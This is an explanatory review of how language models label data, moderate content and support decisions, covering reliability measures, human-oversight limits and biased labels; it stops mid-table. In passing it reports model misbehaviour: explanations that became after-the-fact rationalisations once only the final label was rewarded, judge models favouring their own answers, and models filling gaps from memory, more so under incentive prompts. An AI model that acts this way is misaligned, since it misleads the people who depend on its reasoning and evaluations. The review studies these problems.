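# Language model agents in data annotation, content moderation and decision support: reliability and the limits of human oversight

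## What is being handed to language models, and how is their reliability measured?

A large language model is a system trained on large amounts of text that produces text in response to instructions. Besides writing and answering questions, such models now sort items into categories. In data annotation, a model labels texts, images or records, which researchers then analyse or engineers use to train and test other AI systems. In content moderation, a model judges whether a post breaks a platform's rules, and the platform removes the post, restricts it or leaves it up. In decision support, a model produces a summary, score, recommendation or draft that a person or an office uses to make a decision, such as whether someone gets unemployment benefit.

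Much of this work dates from 2023. Gilardi, Alizadeh and Kubli (2023), in *ChatGPT Outperforms Crowd-Workers for Text-Annotation Tasks*, gave the ChatGPT model gpt-3.5-turbo the codebooks they had written for their research assistants and had it label 6,183 tweets and news articles. Its labels matched the assistants' about 25 percentage points more often than did those of workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small paid online tasks. Each label cost less than a third of a cent, about a thirtieth of what a worker's label cost. Other teams got similar results. *A Survey of GPT-3 Family Large Language Models Including ChatGPT and GPT-4* (2023) describes an experiment in which GPT-3.5 beat crowd workers on one of three tasks and equalled them on the other two. In August 2023, OpenAI's *Using GPT-4 for content moderation* proposed that platforms give GPT-4 the text of their policy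 and let it label posts, which would shorten the time for a policy change from months to hours. According to VentureBeat's *OpenAI promotes GPT-4 as a way to reduce burden*, OpenAI's own figures showed that GPT-4 did better than moderators with little training and worse than experienced ones. These models are now several generations old and their scores are a poor guide to the performance of current ones, but the method and the measures are still in use.

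### The common form

Annotation, moderation and decision support all involve a text or record, a written rule, a judgement and a consequence. Liu, Lu and colleagues (2025) formalise the moderation version in *Scaling Reinforcement Learning for Content Moderation with Large Language Models*, a study from Meta. Their prompt combines an instruction, a policy and a piece of content, and the model estimates the probability that the content violates the policy. If the probability reaches a threshold, the system outputs "violation". Gilardi and colleagues did the same with a research codebook as the policy and tweets as the content.

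The American Council of Learned Societies (ACLS) sued over cancelled grants at the National Endowment for the Humanities (NEH), a US agency that funds scholarship. The exhibits ACLS has listed include a spreadsheet from Justin Fox of the Department of Government Efficiency, who submitted 1,162 grant descriptions to ChatGPT and asked whether each related "at all to DEI" (diversity, equity and inclusion), with the answer to begin "Yes" or "No". That question was the only criterion, and it did not define DEI. According to ACLS, the answers informed decisions to terminate grants.

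Data annotation and content moderation differ in who is harmed by a mistake and whether it can be undone. A wrong label in a dataset harms the researcher who relies on it and the people who read the published research, but someone can relabel the texts as long as they still exist. In moderation, a wrongful removal harms the person who posted, and a missed violation harms the people who see it. The platform can restore a removed post, but it can't recover the audience the post would have had that day.

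In decision support, an error affects one applicant or claimant, who may not know that a model was involved, and reversing it can take an appeal or a lawsuit. The NEH terminations date from April 2025, but Judge Colleen McMahon did not bar the government from giving them effect until 7 May 2026, according to the Free Speech Center. The agency then began restoring grants. In an email among the exhibits, an NEH division director reports that the agency had been unable to reinstate five fellowships. The government had argued that any sorting by viewpoint was ChatGPT's doing. McMahon rejected this argument, according to PBS's *Judge finds Trump's DOGE-led cancellation of humanities grants unconstitutional*, and called ChatGPT "the Government's chosen instrument".

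### Degrees of autonomy

Engineers were grading automation long before language models. *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026) traces the practice to Sheridan and Verplank's ten-level scale for remotely operated undersea machines. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (2025) proposes five levels for AI agents, each named for the role left to the user: operator, collaborator, consultant, approver and observer.

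An agent here is a language model that carries out a task over several steps, using tools or taking actions, without a person approving each step. *Transforming Data Annotation with AI Agents* (2025) describes such systems for labelling, with separate roles for planning the work, labelling and checking quality. But much annotation and moderation is simpler, with the model returning one label for one prompt. For such work, it is more useful to ask at what point, if any, a person reviews an individual case.

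In more cautious uses, the model only assists a human moderator, who still makes the judgement. *Large Language Models in the Abuse Detection Pipeline* (Kath, Badhe and colleagues, 2026) describes models that summarise video transcripts or long comment threads for moderators and draft the explanation that goes to the user.

Nevada's unemployment appeals go a step further by having the model decide and a person review. The Nevada Independent describes a tool that processes the documents from an appeals hearing, checks them against state law and produces a ruling, which a referee must sign. In tests the tool sometimes cited the wrong law or missed documents, faults that the agency says it has fixed. According to an official in Route Fifty's *Nevada turns to AI to speed up unemployment appeals* (2025), the draft takes two minutes and the referee's check another three to five, for work that used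 to take hours. A person formally reviews every case, but may miss a wrong citation in a five-minute check because of automation bias, the tendency of people to accept a machine's output without enough checking. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* lists "meaningless approvals" as an open problem for agents that need a user's sign-off.

In some systems the model decides and people audit. Pinterest uses language models to help estimate how much of what its users see breaks the rules. Rather than having a person approve each label, the company keeps validating the estimates against a "golden set" of items that subject experts have curated (Tian, Paine and colleagues, 2026, *Decision Quality Evaluation Framework*). This shows Pinterest how good its labeller is in general, but not whether a particular post got the right label.

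Finally, the model can decide and act. *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (OpenAI, 2025) describes an internal model called Safety Reasoner that evaluates images and videos while other OpenAI models are generating them and blocks the unsafe ones in real time. No person reviews the decision before the block takes effect. Platforms are also moving towards letting models judge and act on ordinary users' posts, most visibly Meta, which is replacing human reviewers with language models.

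### A written rule in place of labelled examples

Platforms automated moderation well before 2023, using trained classifiers. *Policy-as-Prompt* (Palla, Redondo García and colleagues, 2025) describes this older pipeline. A company writes guidelines, annotators use them to label a large number of posts, and a training procedure adjusts the classifier's internal weights until its outputs fit those labels. The classifier never receives the text of the policy and learns the rule indirectly, from what the forbidden examples have in common. If the rule changes, the company has to collect new labels and train again. Liu and colleagues report that at Meta, going from a few hundred expert labels to a few thousand usually takes several months.

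A language model gets the policy as part of its prompt. This is attractive because changing the rule means editing a document, but it also makes decisions sensitive to how that document is written. Palla and colleagues point out that a large labelled dataset is redundant, so one annotator's misreading is averaged out among thousands of other labels, whereas an ambiguous phrase in a prompt affects every case. Even replacing paragraphs with bullet points or changing the punctuation can shift a model's outputs. *Case as Judge* (2026) also notes that small changes in wording can alter decisions on unchanged content. Its proposed remedy partly returns to labelled examples: the system looks up similar past cases and counts each one that is similar enough as a vote.

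*It is not enough to give your moderation rules to ChatGPT* (Neumann, Turk and colleagues, 2026) points out that the model also receives instructions from its developer, which rank above the platform's policy. A rule that the platform writes as absolute is therefore only one of several instructions to the model, and the platform does not fully control the set.

Language models are not always more accurate than trained classifiers. OpenAI acknowledges that classifiers trained on tens of thousands of good labels can still outperform its gpt-oss-safeguard models, which classify content under whatever policy the user supplies. The language models are also slow and expensive to run, so OpenAI uses small, fast classifiers to pick out the content that Safety Reasoner then assesses. The two approaches overlap, because companies also train language models on labels. OpenAI trained Safety Reasoner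 by rewarding it for matching the judgements of human experts. Liu and colleagues used a similar method and found that a few hundred examples often worked as well as tens of thousands used in ordinary supervised training.

A language model can also give reasons, while a classifier gives only a score, but a sensible explanation is weak evidence that the model applied the rule. When Liu and colleagues rewarded their model only for the correct final label, its explanations shrank from about 250 words to fewer than 50, and the model increasingly fitted its rationales to the label after the fact.

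### Precision, recall and the base rate

Testing a model requires reference labels, which testers treat as correct. These labels usually come from trained people. At Meta, policy makers set the standard by labeling a few hundred examples, and expert reviewers then learn to apply it to other examples.

Testers can use reference labels to count the model's hits and misses. A false positive is a harmless item that the model flags. Precision is the share of flagged items that deserved the flag. Recall is the share of items deserving a flag that the model flagged. Precision and recall can differ widely.

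Suppose a platform receives 1,000,000 posts, 1% of which break the rules, and a model correctly classifies 95% of the violating posts and 95% of the harmless ones.

| | Model flags | Model passes | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Violating posts | 9,500 | 500 | 10,000 |
| Harmless posts | 49,500 | 940,500 | 990,000 |
| Total | 59,000 | 941,000 | 1,000,000 |

Recall is 95%. Precision is 9,500 out of 59,000, or about 16%, so about five of every six flagged posts broke no rule. Harmless posts are so numerous that a 5% error rate among them produces far more wrong flags than correct ones. To reach 90% precision at the same recall, the model would have to wrongly flag no more than about one harmless post in 940.

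A single accuracy figure does not describe reliability. This model is 95% accurate, but a model that flags nothing would be 99% accurate and useless, because only 1% of posts are violations. Precision also depends on the mix of posts. If an earlier filter passes on a batch in which 20% of posts are violations, the same model with the same error rates has a precision of about 83%. A vendor who tests on such a batch will correctly measure a much higher precision than a platform that runs the model on every post.

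The scoring rule can change a model's score just as much. OpenAI's *Performance and baseline evaluations of gpt-oss-safeguard-120b and gpt-oss-safeguard-20b* (2025) reports that the larger model scored 82.9% and 79.3% on two public test sets, measured by F1, a kind of average of precision and recall that drops sharply if either is low. The same model scored 46.3% on an internal test, where OpenAI supplied several policies at once and counted an answer as correct only if it matched the reference label on every one. The texts differ between the tests, so not all of the gap comes from the scoring, but strict scoring alone can lower a score considerably. A model that is right nine times in ten on each of seven unrelated policies gets all seven right only 48% of the time.

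### Agreement and calibration

Researchers often report how often two labellers give the same label. The raw percentage misleads when one label is rare. Two people who each flag 1% of posts at random, without looking, will agree on about 98% of them, since both leave nearly everything alone. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e)

Here p_o is the observed share of items on which the two labellers agree, and p_e is the share on which they would agree by chance, given how often each uses each label. Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance, so the two random flaggers get 0. The model in the table agrees with the reference labels on 95% of posts, but chance would produce 93.2% agreement, so its kappa is only about 0.26. Krippendorff's alpha is a related measure that also works with more than two labellers and with missing labels.

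Gilardi and colleagues report raw percentage agreement of 56% for the crowd workers, 79% for the trained annotators, and 91% or 97% for ChatGPT, depending on a setting that controls how random its output is. The ChatGPT figures compare two runs of the same model, so they measure its consistency, and it can give the same wrong label both times.

Calibration concerns the probability that a model attaches to a label. A model is well calibrated if, for example, about 80% of the posts it scores at 0.8 are violations. Platforms need calibrated scores to set a sensible threshold and to decide which doubtful cases to send to a person. Liu and colleagues found that models which write out their reasoning before they answer are poorly calibrated, with scores clustered near 0 and 1. The reasoning has often already stated the conclusion by the time the model produces the label, so the score mostly reflects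 how well the label fits the reasoning rather than how clear the case was. They partly correct this by running the same post many times and averaging the scores. If 60% of the runs end in "violation", the average is near 0.6.

### When the reference label is an opinion

All these measures treat the reference label as correct. That is reasonable when the question is whether a text contains an email address, but when it is whether a joke is hateful, the label records one person's opinion or what several people settled on. *Transforming Data Annotation with AI Agents* puts agreement between human annotators as low as 60 to 70% on subjective tasks such as detecting emotion. Kath and colleagues cite work in which people reached only moderate agreement on whether subtly toxic statements were harmful, and other work in which annotators' psychological traits predicted how many messages they marked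 as harmful. A different group of annotators could therefore produce different reference labels and change the model's score.

How testers handle disagreement between annotators also affects the score. Gilardi and colleagues measured accuracy only on texts that both trained annotators had labelled the same way, which excluded many of the hardest texts. Even so, ChatGPT's accuracy on the simple question of whether a text was relevant ranged from 59% to 83% across their four datasets. Because the annotators' labels were the standard, no model could have scored higher than the annotators, however good its judgement. The attempt to have people annotate news articles for stance, topic and policy framing failed, so the model could not be scored on those tasks.

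## Do language models label data as well as people do?

Recent language models agree with human annotators about as often as the annotators agree with each other, at least when careful readers without special training apply the same written rules to political texts. This is weak evidence that the models label accurately, because people agree poorly on many of these tasks, and people and models can make the same mistake.

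### A labelling run from start to finish

An annotation run begins with a codebook, which defines the categories and sets rules for doubtful cases. In *Do We Still Need Humans in the Loop?*, Hakimi, Hirlimann and colleagues (2026) looked for anti-immigrant hostility in German comments on the TikTok accounts of six political parties. In a pilot, they asked people a single overall question, and agreement was very low (a kappa of 0.175). They then split the question into whether the comment refers to immigrants, refugees or immigration policy, and whether it portrays these groups negatively, for instance through stereotypes, calls for deportation or blame for social problems. A comment counts as anti-immigrant only if both answers are yes.

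The team then turned its codebook into a prompt, keeping the guidelines word for word and telling the model to return both answers in a fixed format that a program can read. After removing duplicates, empty comments and comments in other languages, the team had 277,902 left. Llama 3.3 70B, a cheaper model, picked out the 25,974 that concerned immigration, and GPT-5.2 labelled them all for $28. Qwen3.5, which anyone can download and run, also labelled them.

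Someone also has to choose the model's settings, above all the temperature, which controls how random its output is. Hakimi and colleagues set it to zero, so that the model always picks the most probable next piece of text, and had the model label each comment once. Messing (2026), in *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking*, warns that a temperature of zero hides a model's uncertainty without removing it. He also cites work in which accuracy at temperature zero still varied between runs because of the computing infrastructure, with a standard deviation of up to nine percentage points.

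Next, a program extracts the label from the model's answer, though this can fail. Qwen3.5 reached its output limit on 136 comments before giving a usable answer, and the team left those comments out of the training data. Refusals are a bigger worry, since a model may refuse to label the most offensive texts, and leaving those out changes the makeup of the dataset. *Validating LLMs in social science* (Desai, Card and Jacobs, 2026) describes one study that discarded texts that had triggered a content filter, and another that kept prompting the model until it produced a number.

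Finally, people check a sample. Six crowd workers labelled 5,000 of the TikTok comments. At least three of them labelled each of the 1,200 comments in the reference set, and the majority label was the standard. An independent expert relabelled 120 of these without seeing the crowd's answers and agreed with the majority on 88.3%. The team also had GPT-5.2, rather than a person, check 500 comments that the topic filter had rejected, and it found no hostile ones.

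Published studies often give language models little guidance and sometimes report no validation. Desai and colleagues searched eight leading social science journals from 2022 to September 2025 and found 27 papers that used language models for a total of 50 measurement tasks. For 29 tasks, the researchers gave the model only a word or short phrase for the concept, such as "offensive", with no definition. Only four tasks had detailed rules in the prompt. For six tasks, the researchers explained how they extracted the label, and for eight they reported no validation. One comparison with human labels covered 50 of 68,000 posts.

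### Labeller, critic and adjudicator

In an agent pipeline, several model calls divide the work. *Transforming Data Annotation with AI Agents* covers designs with one, two or many agents, some of which involve a person only when the rules are unclear. In one common arrangement, a labeller proposes a label with a reason, a critic checks it against the codebook and returns objections, and an adjudicator settles any remaining disputes. All three may be the same model with different prompts.

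A critic helps more when its errors differ from the labeller's. If each model is wrong on 10% of texts and their errors are independent, both are wrong on only 1%. If they are wrong on the same texts, the critic catches none of the labeller's errors.

Calderon, Reichart and Dror (2025), in *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge*, tried a simpler way of combining models, a majority vote across several models and prompts. It did no better than giving a single model four worked examples. Asking a model to reason step by step made results worse in 45% of cases. These experiments didn't test critiques, so they don't settle whether critics help, but they show that extra model calls can add cost without improving accuracy.

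### Beating the annotators one at a time

Calderon and colleagues designed the alt-test to give a yes-or-no answer on whether a model can replace human annotators. It requires at least three people to have labelled the same 50 to 100 texts, but doesn't require an answer key.

The test removes one person, j, and treats the others as the standard. For each text it computes the share of the remaining people who gave the same label as the model, and the share who gave the same label as person j. The model scores a point if its share is at least as high as person j's, and person j scores a point if theirs is at least as high as the model's. Both score when they tie. Averaging over the texts gives ρ_j^f for the model and ρ_j^h for the person. The model beats person j if a statistical test supports

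ρ_j^f > ρ_j^h − ε

Here ε is an allowance for the higher cost of human labour. Calderon and colleagues set it at 0.1 for crowd workers, 0.15 for skilled annotators and 0.2 for experts. They repeat the comparison for each of the m people and correct for the number of tests. The winning rate is then

ω = (number of people the model beats) / m

The model passes if ω is at least 0.5. For ratings and free text, the test uses numerical distance or textual similarity instead of the share of matching labels.

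The test's allowance of 0.2 is generous. Suppose that on 100 texts an expert is closer to the other experts 18 times, the model is closer 9 times, and they tie 73 times. Ties count for both, so the expert scores 0.91 and the model 0.82. The expert was closer twice as often as the model, but the test counts the comparison as a win for the model because the gap of 0.09 is far enough below the allowance (p ≈ 0.017). If the comparisons with two other experts come out the same way, the model passes with a perfect winning rate. Passing therefore means the model is good enough for its price, by a standard the researcher chose, not that it is as good as an expert.

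Calderon and colleagues ran the test on ten datasets. The table gives their results for prompts without worked examples. Two of the six models could not process images, so the last two tasks have results for only four.

| Dataset | Task | Annotators | Models that passed |
|---|---|---|---|
| WAX | Name the relation between two associated words | Crowd workers | 2 of 6 |
| LGBTeen | Assess emotional support that language models gave to queer youth | Experts | 2 of 6 |
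| MT-Bench | Compare two conversations with language models | Experts | 0 of 6 |
| Framing | Answer yes-or-no questions about the framing of climate articles | Skilled annotators | 5 of 6 |
| CEBaB-A | Judge the sentiment of restaurant reviews on four aspects | Crowd workers | 5 of 6 |
| SummEval | Rate machine-written summaries on four aspects | Experts | 0 of 6 |
| 10k Prompts | Rate the quality of prompts | Skilled annotators | 2 of 6 |
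| CEBaB-S | Give restaurant reviews one to five stars | Crowd workers | 6 of 6 |
| Lesion | Score melanoma-related features in skin images | Skilled annotators | 2 of 4 |
| KiloGram | Describe abstract tangram images | Crowd workers | 1 of 4 |

Results also varied within datasets. On the skin images, every model passed the test on colour features but struggled with asymmetry and irregular borders. When the prompt included four worked examples, two models passed on SummEval, so MT-Bench was the only dataset on which no model passed with any prompt. The six models were GPT-4o, GPT-4o mini, two versions of Gemini 1.5, Llama 3.1 and Mistral 7B. All date from 2024, so their failures may not carry over to current models.

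### Blending into the crowd

*Can We Hide Machines in the Crowd?* (He, Leng and colleagues, 2025) tests whether a model can replace a person in a group of annotators without detectably changing the group's agreement. The researchers computed Krippendorff's alpha, a measure of agreement, for a group of people, then recomputed it after replacing one person at a time with GPT-4o mini. The model passes if the average change in alpha is reliably smaller than a margin based on the difference in alpha between two all-human groups.

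GPT-4o mini passed on film ratings from the MovieLens dataset (p = 0.004). It failed on statements about COVID-19 from the fact-checking site PolitiFact, which people had rated for truthfulness on a three-level scale (p = 0.155). He and colleagues attribute the difference to the tasks, because rating films like an average viewer mostly requires knowing common opinion, while judging a political claim requires evidence.

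The test could hardly distinguish a good labeller from a random one on the PolitiFact claims. Human agreement was very low on both tasks, with an alpha of 0.199 for the films and 0.098 for the claims, so there was little agreement for a bad labeller to disrupt. With 43 people in the group, replacing one of them also barely changes overall agreement. On the claims, alpha was 0.100 with the model in the group, but the model failed the test because the data could not rule out a difference larger than the margin of 0.034. When the researchers used random labels instead, alpha fell only to 0.090, well within that margin, and the random labels came closer to passing than the model did (p = 0.092 against 0.155).

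### Newer models and fourteen codebooks

*Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* (Nakamura, Tan and Yean, 2026) is the broadest comparison of human coders with recent models. It covers one concept, such as negative campaigning or moral rhetoric, from each of 14 published political science studies, with 100 texts per study. Three human coders and 13 models, from Mistral 7B to GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.6, labelled the texts using the same codebooks.

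In the seven studies where the human coders agreed best, their average agreement (alpha) was 0.61, and every model except Mistral 7B had an alpha between 0.47 and 0.64 with them. In the other seven studies, the coders' alpha was 0.28, and the same models' alpha with them ranged from 0.29 to 0.44. The team also recruited 165 crowd workers, who agreed with the three coders less than the models did.

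Models and people also had trouble with the same texts. In the more reliable studies, the models matched a third coder about 89% of the time when the other two coders agreed, and 66% when they did not. Disagreement between models was about three times as high on texts that the coders disagreed on. Rewriting a vague codebook for the concept of an adversary's domestic politics raised agreement among the human coders from about 0.27 to 0.64. Several recent models then reached agreement of between 0.54 and 0.64 with those coders, though two small older models did worse with the longer instructions.

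Nakamura and colleagues conclude that much apparent model error is ambiguity in the text or the rule, and that labelling quality alone gives little reason to prefer attentive human coders. But the three coders were the paper's authors, doctoral students who deliberately had no training, pilot round or discussion of hard cases. This kept the comparison fair, since the models had no such help, but they acknowledge that it probably understates what a trained team would achieve. Their result supports replacing people who apply a codebook without training. It does not show whether models match a team that has spent weeks working out what the codebook means.

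### When everyone agrees on the wrong label

Agreement shows that labellers apply a rule in the same way, but not that their labels measure the concept the researcher has in mind, which is known as construct validity. Pita (2026) argues in *Correct Codes for the Wrong Reasons?* that a model can reach the right label through a surface feature that usually accompanies the concept, and that an agreement score cannot reveal this.

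In one study, ChatGPT and human raters judged romantic attraction from transcripts of speed dates, and researchers compared their judgments with whether the couples had exchanged contact details. The model's scores correlated with the raters' at between 0.21 and 0.35, but both correlated with whether couples exchanged details at only about 0.12. The model and the raters both took negative phrasing as a sign of rejection, although it weakly predicted attraction in these conversations. An evaluation that used the human ratings as its reference would have given the model credit for making the same mistake as the raters.

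In another of Pita's cases, adding worked examples to a prompt reversed the direction of a model's errors. Without the examples, the model marked appeals to authority in a set of texts 96% more often than people did, and with them, 38% less often. Errors can also vary with the speaker's characteristics, as they did on ten of 19 codes when four models coded 2,407 interviews with Rohingya refugees and their Bangladeshi hosts. A conventional classifier trained on the same codes had this problem on only one. Such patterns can create false findings in any analysis that uses the labels.

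Much of this evidence comes from models of the GPT-4 generation or older, but the TikTok study found a shared error in newer ones. GPT-5.2 and Qwen3.5 were each tested in two configurations, and all four marked comments about border control as anti-immigrant 45 to 63 percentage points more often than the crowd workers did. Hakimi and colleagues suggest this happens because words about borders tend to appear alongside negative language, whatever the writer's position.

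This is a problem for the workflow that Nakamura and colleagues recommend, in which people review the texts on which models disagree. It will tend to miss texts that all the models get wrong in the same way, so the first human check should use a random sample, as they also advise. The crowd's labels are also open to question, because the six workers were mostly white and all lived in Germany, and another group might have labelled some texts differently.

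Pita proposes breaking a concept into yes-or-no questions, requiring a quotation from the text for each answer, and combining the answers by a stated rule. To label a text for the moral value of care, for example, a model would report separately whether the text refers to suffering, whether a living being's welfare is at stake, and whether the writer takes a stance on it. A researcher can then see which answer decided the label. Pita has not yet published a full demonstration.

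The two-question TikTok prompt, a simple version of this idea, moved GPT-5.2 closer to the crowd on 17 of 22 topics, but slightly further away on border control. GPT-5.2 marked 62% of comments about welfare and economic competition as hostile when asked a single overall question, but 34% when asked two, which is almost exactly the crowd's rate. Because this comparison still relies on human labels, it can't rule out an error that the model and the crowd share.

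Researchers can also check a model without comparing its labels to existing ones. Desai and colleagues give the example of a model that codes survey answers for fear about neighbourhood safety. A researcher could give it complaints about the neighbourhood that are unrelated to safety and see whether it wrongly codes them as fear, or test whether its labels correlate with something external, such as working street lamps. Few researchers run such checks. Of the 42 tasks in Desai and colleagues' survey that had any validation, 28 had only one kind, usually a comparison with existing labels.

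### Disagreement that goes missing

On a question of opinion, disagreement among annotators may be the correct result. If 60 of 100 people call a joke hateful and 40 don't, a single label discards the view of the 40. Projects with human annotators also lose this information when they reduce the answers to a majority vote, but they can go back to the individual answers. A model that labels each text once at temperature zero provides no record of disagreement, and running it many times measures the model's uncertainty rather than how people differ.

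The alt-test does not penalise a model for leaving out minority views. Calderon and colleagues prove that, for tasks with fixed categories, the test's ideal labeller always gives the majority label, so a model can get a perfect score without ever expressing a minority view. They propose a modified version for subjective tasks. GPT-4o mini narrowed the range of answers in a different way on the PolitiFact claims, by choosing ratings in the middle of the scale over clear verdicts of true or false.

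The loss can also affect classifiers trained on the labels. Hakimi and colleagues trained small classifiers on human labels and on model labels. Those trained on human labels were more than 90% confident in 2 to 14% of their errors, compared with 11 to 30% for those trained on GPT-5.2's labels and 21 to 39% for those trained on Qwen3.5's. A plausible reason is that several people had labelled similar comments differently, which made the classifier less confident, while a model's labels are more uniform. A platform that sends only low-confidence cases to human reviewers would then miss a larger share of the errors made by a classifier trained on model labels.

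### Labels that train and grade other models

Even with these defects, model labels can be good training material. Hakimi and colleagues trained four small German or multilingual language models to detect hostile comments and scored them by macro-F1, the average of the F1 scores for hostile and other comments. ModernGBERT, which had the best results, scored 0.726 when trained on 3,800 human labels, which cost $316. It scored 0.760 with the same number of GPT-5.2 labels and 0.771 with 24,774 of them, which cost $28. The large set of GPT-5.2 labels produced higher scores than the human labels for three of the four small models, and Qwen3.5's labels produced roughly the same scores as the human ones.

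This comparison put the human labels at a disadvantage because each came from one crowd worker, while the reference labels were majority votes. Having several workers label each comment would have produced cleaner training data but cost more. The larger number of model labels also compensates only for random mistakes. If 20,000 labels share the same bias, a classifier trained on them learns it.

Developers also use language models as judges, to score other models' answers or choose the better of two. This is the task in MT-Bench, the only dataset where no model passed the alt-test. The MT-Bench experts often disagreed with each other, which makes the test hard for any model to pass, so the task may explain the failure as much as the quality of the models' judgments does.

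The choice of which model acts as judge can affect scores more than any other part of the set-up. Messing had a panel of three models rate the safety of 141 answers from GPT-5.1, Claude Opus 4.5, Grok 4.1 Fast and DeepSeek Chat v3.1. Differences connected with the judges accounted for 73% of the uncertainty in the average score, while the wording of the prompt on its own accounted for less than 0.5%. He estimates that using three judges and three prompts instead of one of each would cut the standard error by 49%, at nine times the cost. Averaging over judges makes a score more stable but cannot correct an error that they all share.

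A model acting as a judge may also favour its own answers. Researchers named this self-preference, or self-enhancement bias, in 2023. *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* (2026) lists it among several known biases, such as favouring an answer for its position or length. *MLLM-as-a-Judge Exhibits Model Preference Bias* (2026) points out that a model may prefer its own text because that text is better, which makes the bias hard to measure.

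Separating a judge's bias toward its own answers from a real difference in quality requires a measure of quality that does not come from the judge. If people prefer model A's answers to model B's 60% of the time, and A as judge picks its own 70% of the time, only the ten-point difference could be bias, and some of that may come from a tendency to favor long answers, whichever model wrote them. Researchers are still arguing over the measurements, and *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* (2026) examines whether they are valid. Until that is settled, a developer who ranks its own model with a judge from the same family needs human ratings of at least a sample of the answers.

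## What happens to conclusions drawn from machine-made labels?

Researchers mostly use labels to estimate things like how common hate speech is on a platform, or whether one party's manifestos are more right-wing than another's. A model can label nine texts in ten correctly and the estimate can still be wrong. If the model's mistakes mostly go in one direction, labelling more texts won't fix the estimate and will make it look more certain.

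### Why more texts don't help

Suppose a share p of the texts belongs in a category. The model misses a share a of those texts and wrongly adds a share b of all the others. On average, the share it reports is

p(1 − a) + (1 − p)b

which differs from the true share by (1 − p)b − pa. The number of texts does not appear in this difference. If 10% of posts are hostile, and the model misses 10% of these and flags 5% of the harmless ones, it will report about 13.5% whether it labels a thousand posts or a million. The usual 95% confidence interval shrinks from about ±2.1 points to ±0.07 points, because it allows only for chance in the choice of posts. Both intervals exclude the true 10%.

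Comparing two groups only partly removes the problem. If the model's error rates are the same in both groups, the measured difference shrinks to (1 − a − b) times the true one, and a statistical test may miss it. If the error rates differ, the labels can show a difference that does not exist. Suppose 20% of the posts from each of two parties are hostile, and the model catches 80% of the hostile posts from both. The first party writes more about border control, which GPT-5.2 tended to mark as hostile in the TikTok study, so the model wrongly flags 10% of that party's harmless posts and 5% of the second party's. In total, it flags 24% of the first party's posts and 20% of the second's. With 200 posts per party, this gap could easily be chance. With 1,000 it is statistically significant (p ≈ 0.03), and with 10,000 almost any reader would accept it. In a regression, the uneven errors bias the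 estimated effect of party in the same way.

The choice of model and prompt adds a further error that the usual confidence interval does not include. Messing had three models judge 4,676 pairs of chatbot answers, using five prompts for each pair. The pairs came from Chatbot Arena, a website where people vote for the better of two answers. He checked how often the 95% interval from a single model and prompt contained the average over all fifteen combinations. It did so at a reasonable rate with 100 pairs but only 78% of the time with 2,000, because each combination has its own average and the interval narrows around that average as the sample grows. In his tests on safety ratings and political ideology, the ordinary standard errors were 53 to 70% too small.

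Coverage returned to at least 95% when the analysis averaged over several judges and prompts and counted the spread between them as part of the uncertainty. This also raised agreement with the human votes from 67.0% to 72.5% when the models rated each answer separately. But the coverage test used the models' average as its target, not the human votes.

### Errors with a direction

Kotte (2026), in *Two Wrongs, No Right*, tested three small open models for social-desirability bias, a tendency to give the label that seems proper rather than the one that fits the text. The models labeled tweets from TweetEval, a public collection with human labels, on six tasks with four prompts each. The table shows the results with a plain prompt for hate speech and opposition to abortion.

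| Model | Hateful tweets missed | Harmless tweets flagged | Estimated share of hate speech (reference 43.0%) | Estimated share opposing abortion (reference 67.5%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zephyr | 31.6% | 23.9% | 43.0% | 27.9% |
| Mistral | 5.1% | 60.4% | 75.2% | 43.9% |
| Qwen2.5 | 6.5% | 53.3% | 70.6% | 43.9% |

A researcher who used Mistral would conclude that three quarters of the tweets were hateful. Zephyr's estimate is exactly right, but only because its misses and false alarms cancel out when 43% of the tweets are hateful. With the same error rates on a collection where 10% are hateful, it would label about 28% as hateful. When labelling offensive language, Zephyr missed 73% of the offensive tweets and flagged only 3% of the others. All three models mislabelled some tweets opposing abortion as neutral, which makes opinion look more moderate than it is.

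Changing the prompt did not reliably help. An instruction about safety and fairness lowered Mistral's estimate of opposition to abortion from 43.9% to 37.1%, while letting it reason first raised the estimate to 53.9%. This was the best estimate from the twelve combinations of model and prompt, but it was still 13.6 points too low.

These models have only seven billion parameters each, and current ones would probably make fewer errors of this kind. Kotte also can't show that a tendency to give proper-seeming answers caused the errors, because the models differ in their training data and methods as well as in how their developers taught them to behave. Mistral may apply a broader definition of hate speech than the people who labelled the tweets. Either way, a researcher who switches models halfway through a project could reverse a finding without noticing.

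Newer models can make errors that depend on who a text is about. In *When the Text Is Silent*, Wang and Song (2026) wrote short texts about ordinary people, using either the name of one of 995 public figures or a matched name that belongs to nobody famous. They told GPT-5.6 Luna, Gemini 3.8 Flash and Claude Sonnet 5.5 to use only the text and to answer "cannot determine" when the answer was not in it. When a text contradicted what the models had learned about the public figure, all three followed the text. But when a text left out the person's occupation, age or country, GPT-5.6 Luna sometimes filled the gap from memory. It gave the public figure's occupation more often for famous names than for matched ones, by 17.0 percentage points. The difference was 14.9 points for age and 6.8 points for country.

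Almost all of these labels (98.6%) were true of the famous person, so a researcher who checked them against an encyclopaedia would find nothing wrong. But they do not describe the text, and they appear only for people the model recognises, which could distort any comparison between well-known and obscure people. Warning in the prompt that inaccurate annotators would lose their place on the project raised the rate of such labels by 8.7 points, and promising a bonus for specific answers raised it by 12.4 points. Wang and Song eliminated the shortcuts by hiding the names, or by adding a sentence saying that the person may just share a name with someone famous, though both remedies made the gender labels somewhat worse.

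### One hypothesis, two sets of labels

Baumann, Röttger and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Model Hacking*, measured how often such errors change a study's conclusion. They collected 37 annotation tasks from 21 published datasets and had 18 models produce 13 million labels, using five to seven prompts per task. They drew up 2,361 hypotheses that researchers might plausibly test with these data, such as whether Conservative manifestos in Britain contain more right-wing economic positions than Labour ones. They tested each hypothesis with a logistic regression on the human labels, treated that result as correct, and repeated the test with each set of model labels.

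They distinguish four kinds of error. The table gives the rate of each for GPT-4o, which had the lowest overall risk, for Llama 3.2 1B, which had the highest, and for labels assigned at random.

| Error | What happens | GPT-4o | Llama 3.2 1B | Random labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Type I | Model labels show a significant difference where human labels show none | 26.3% | 25.8% | 8.0% |
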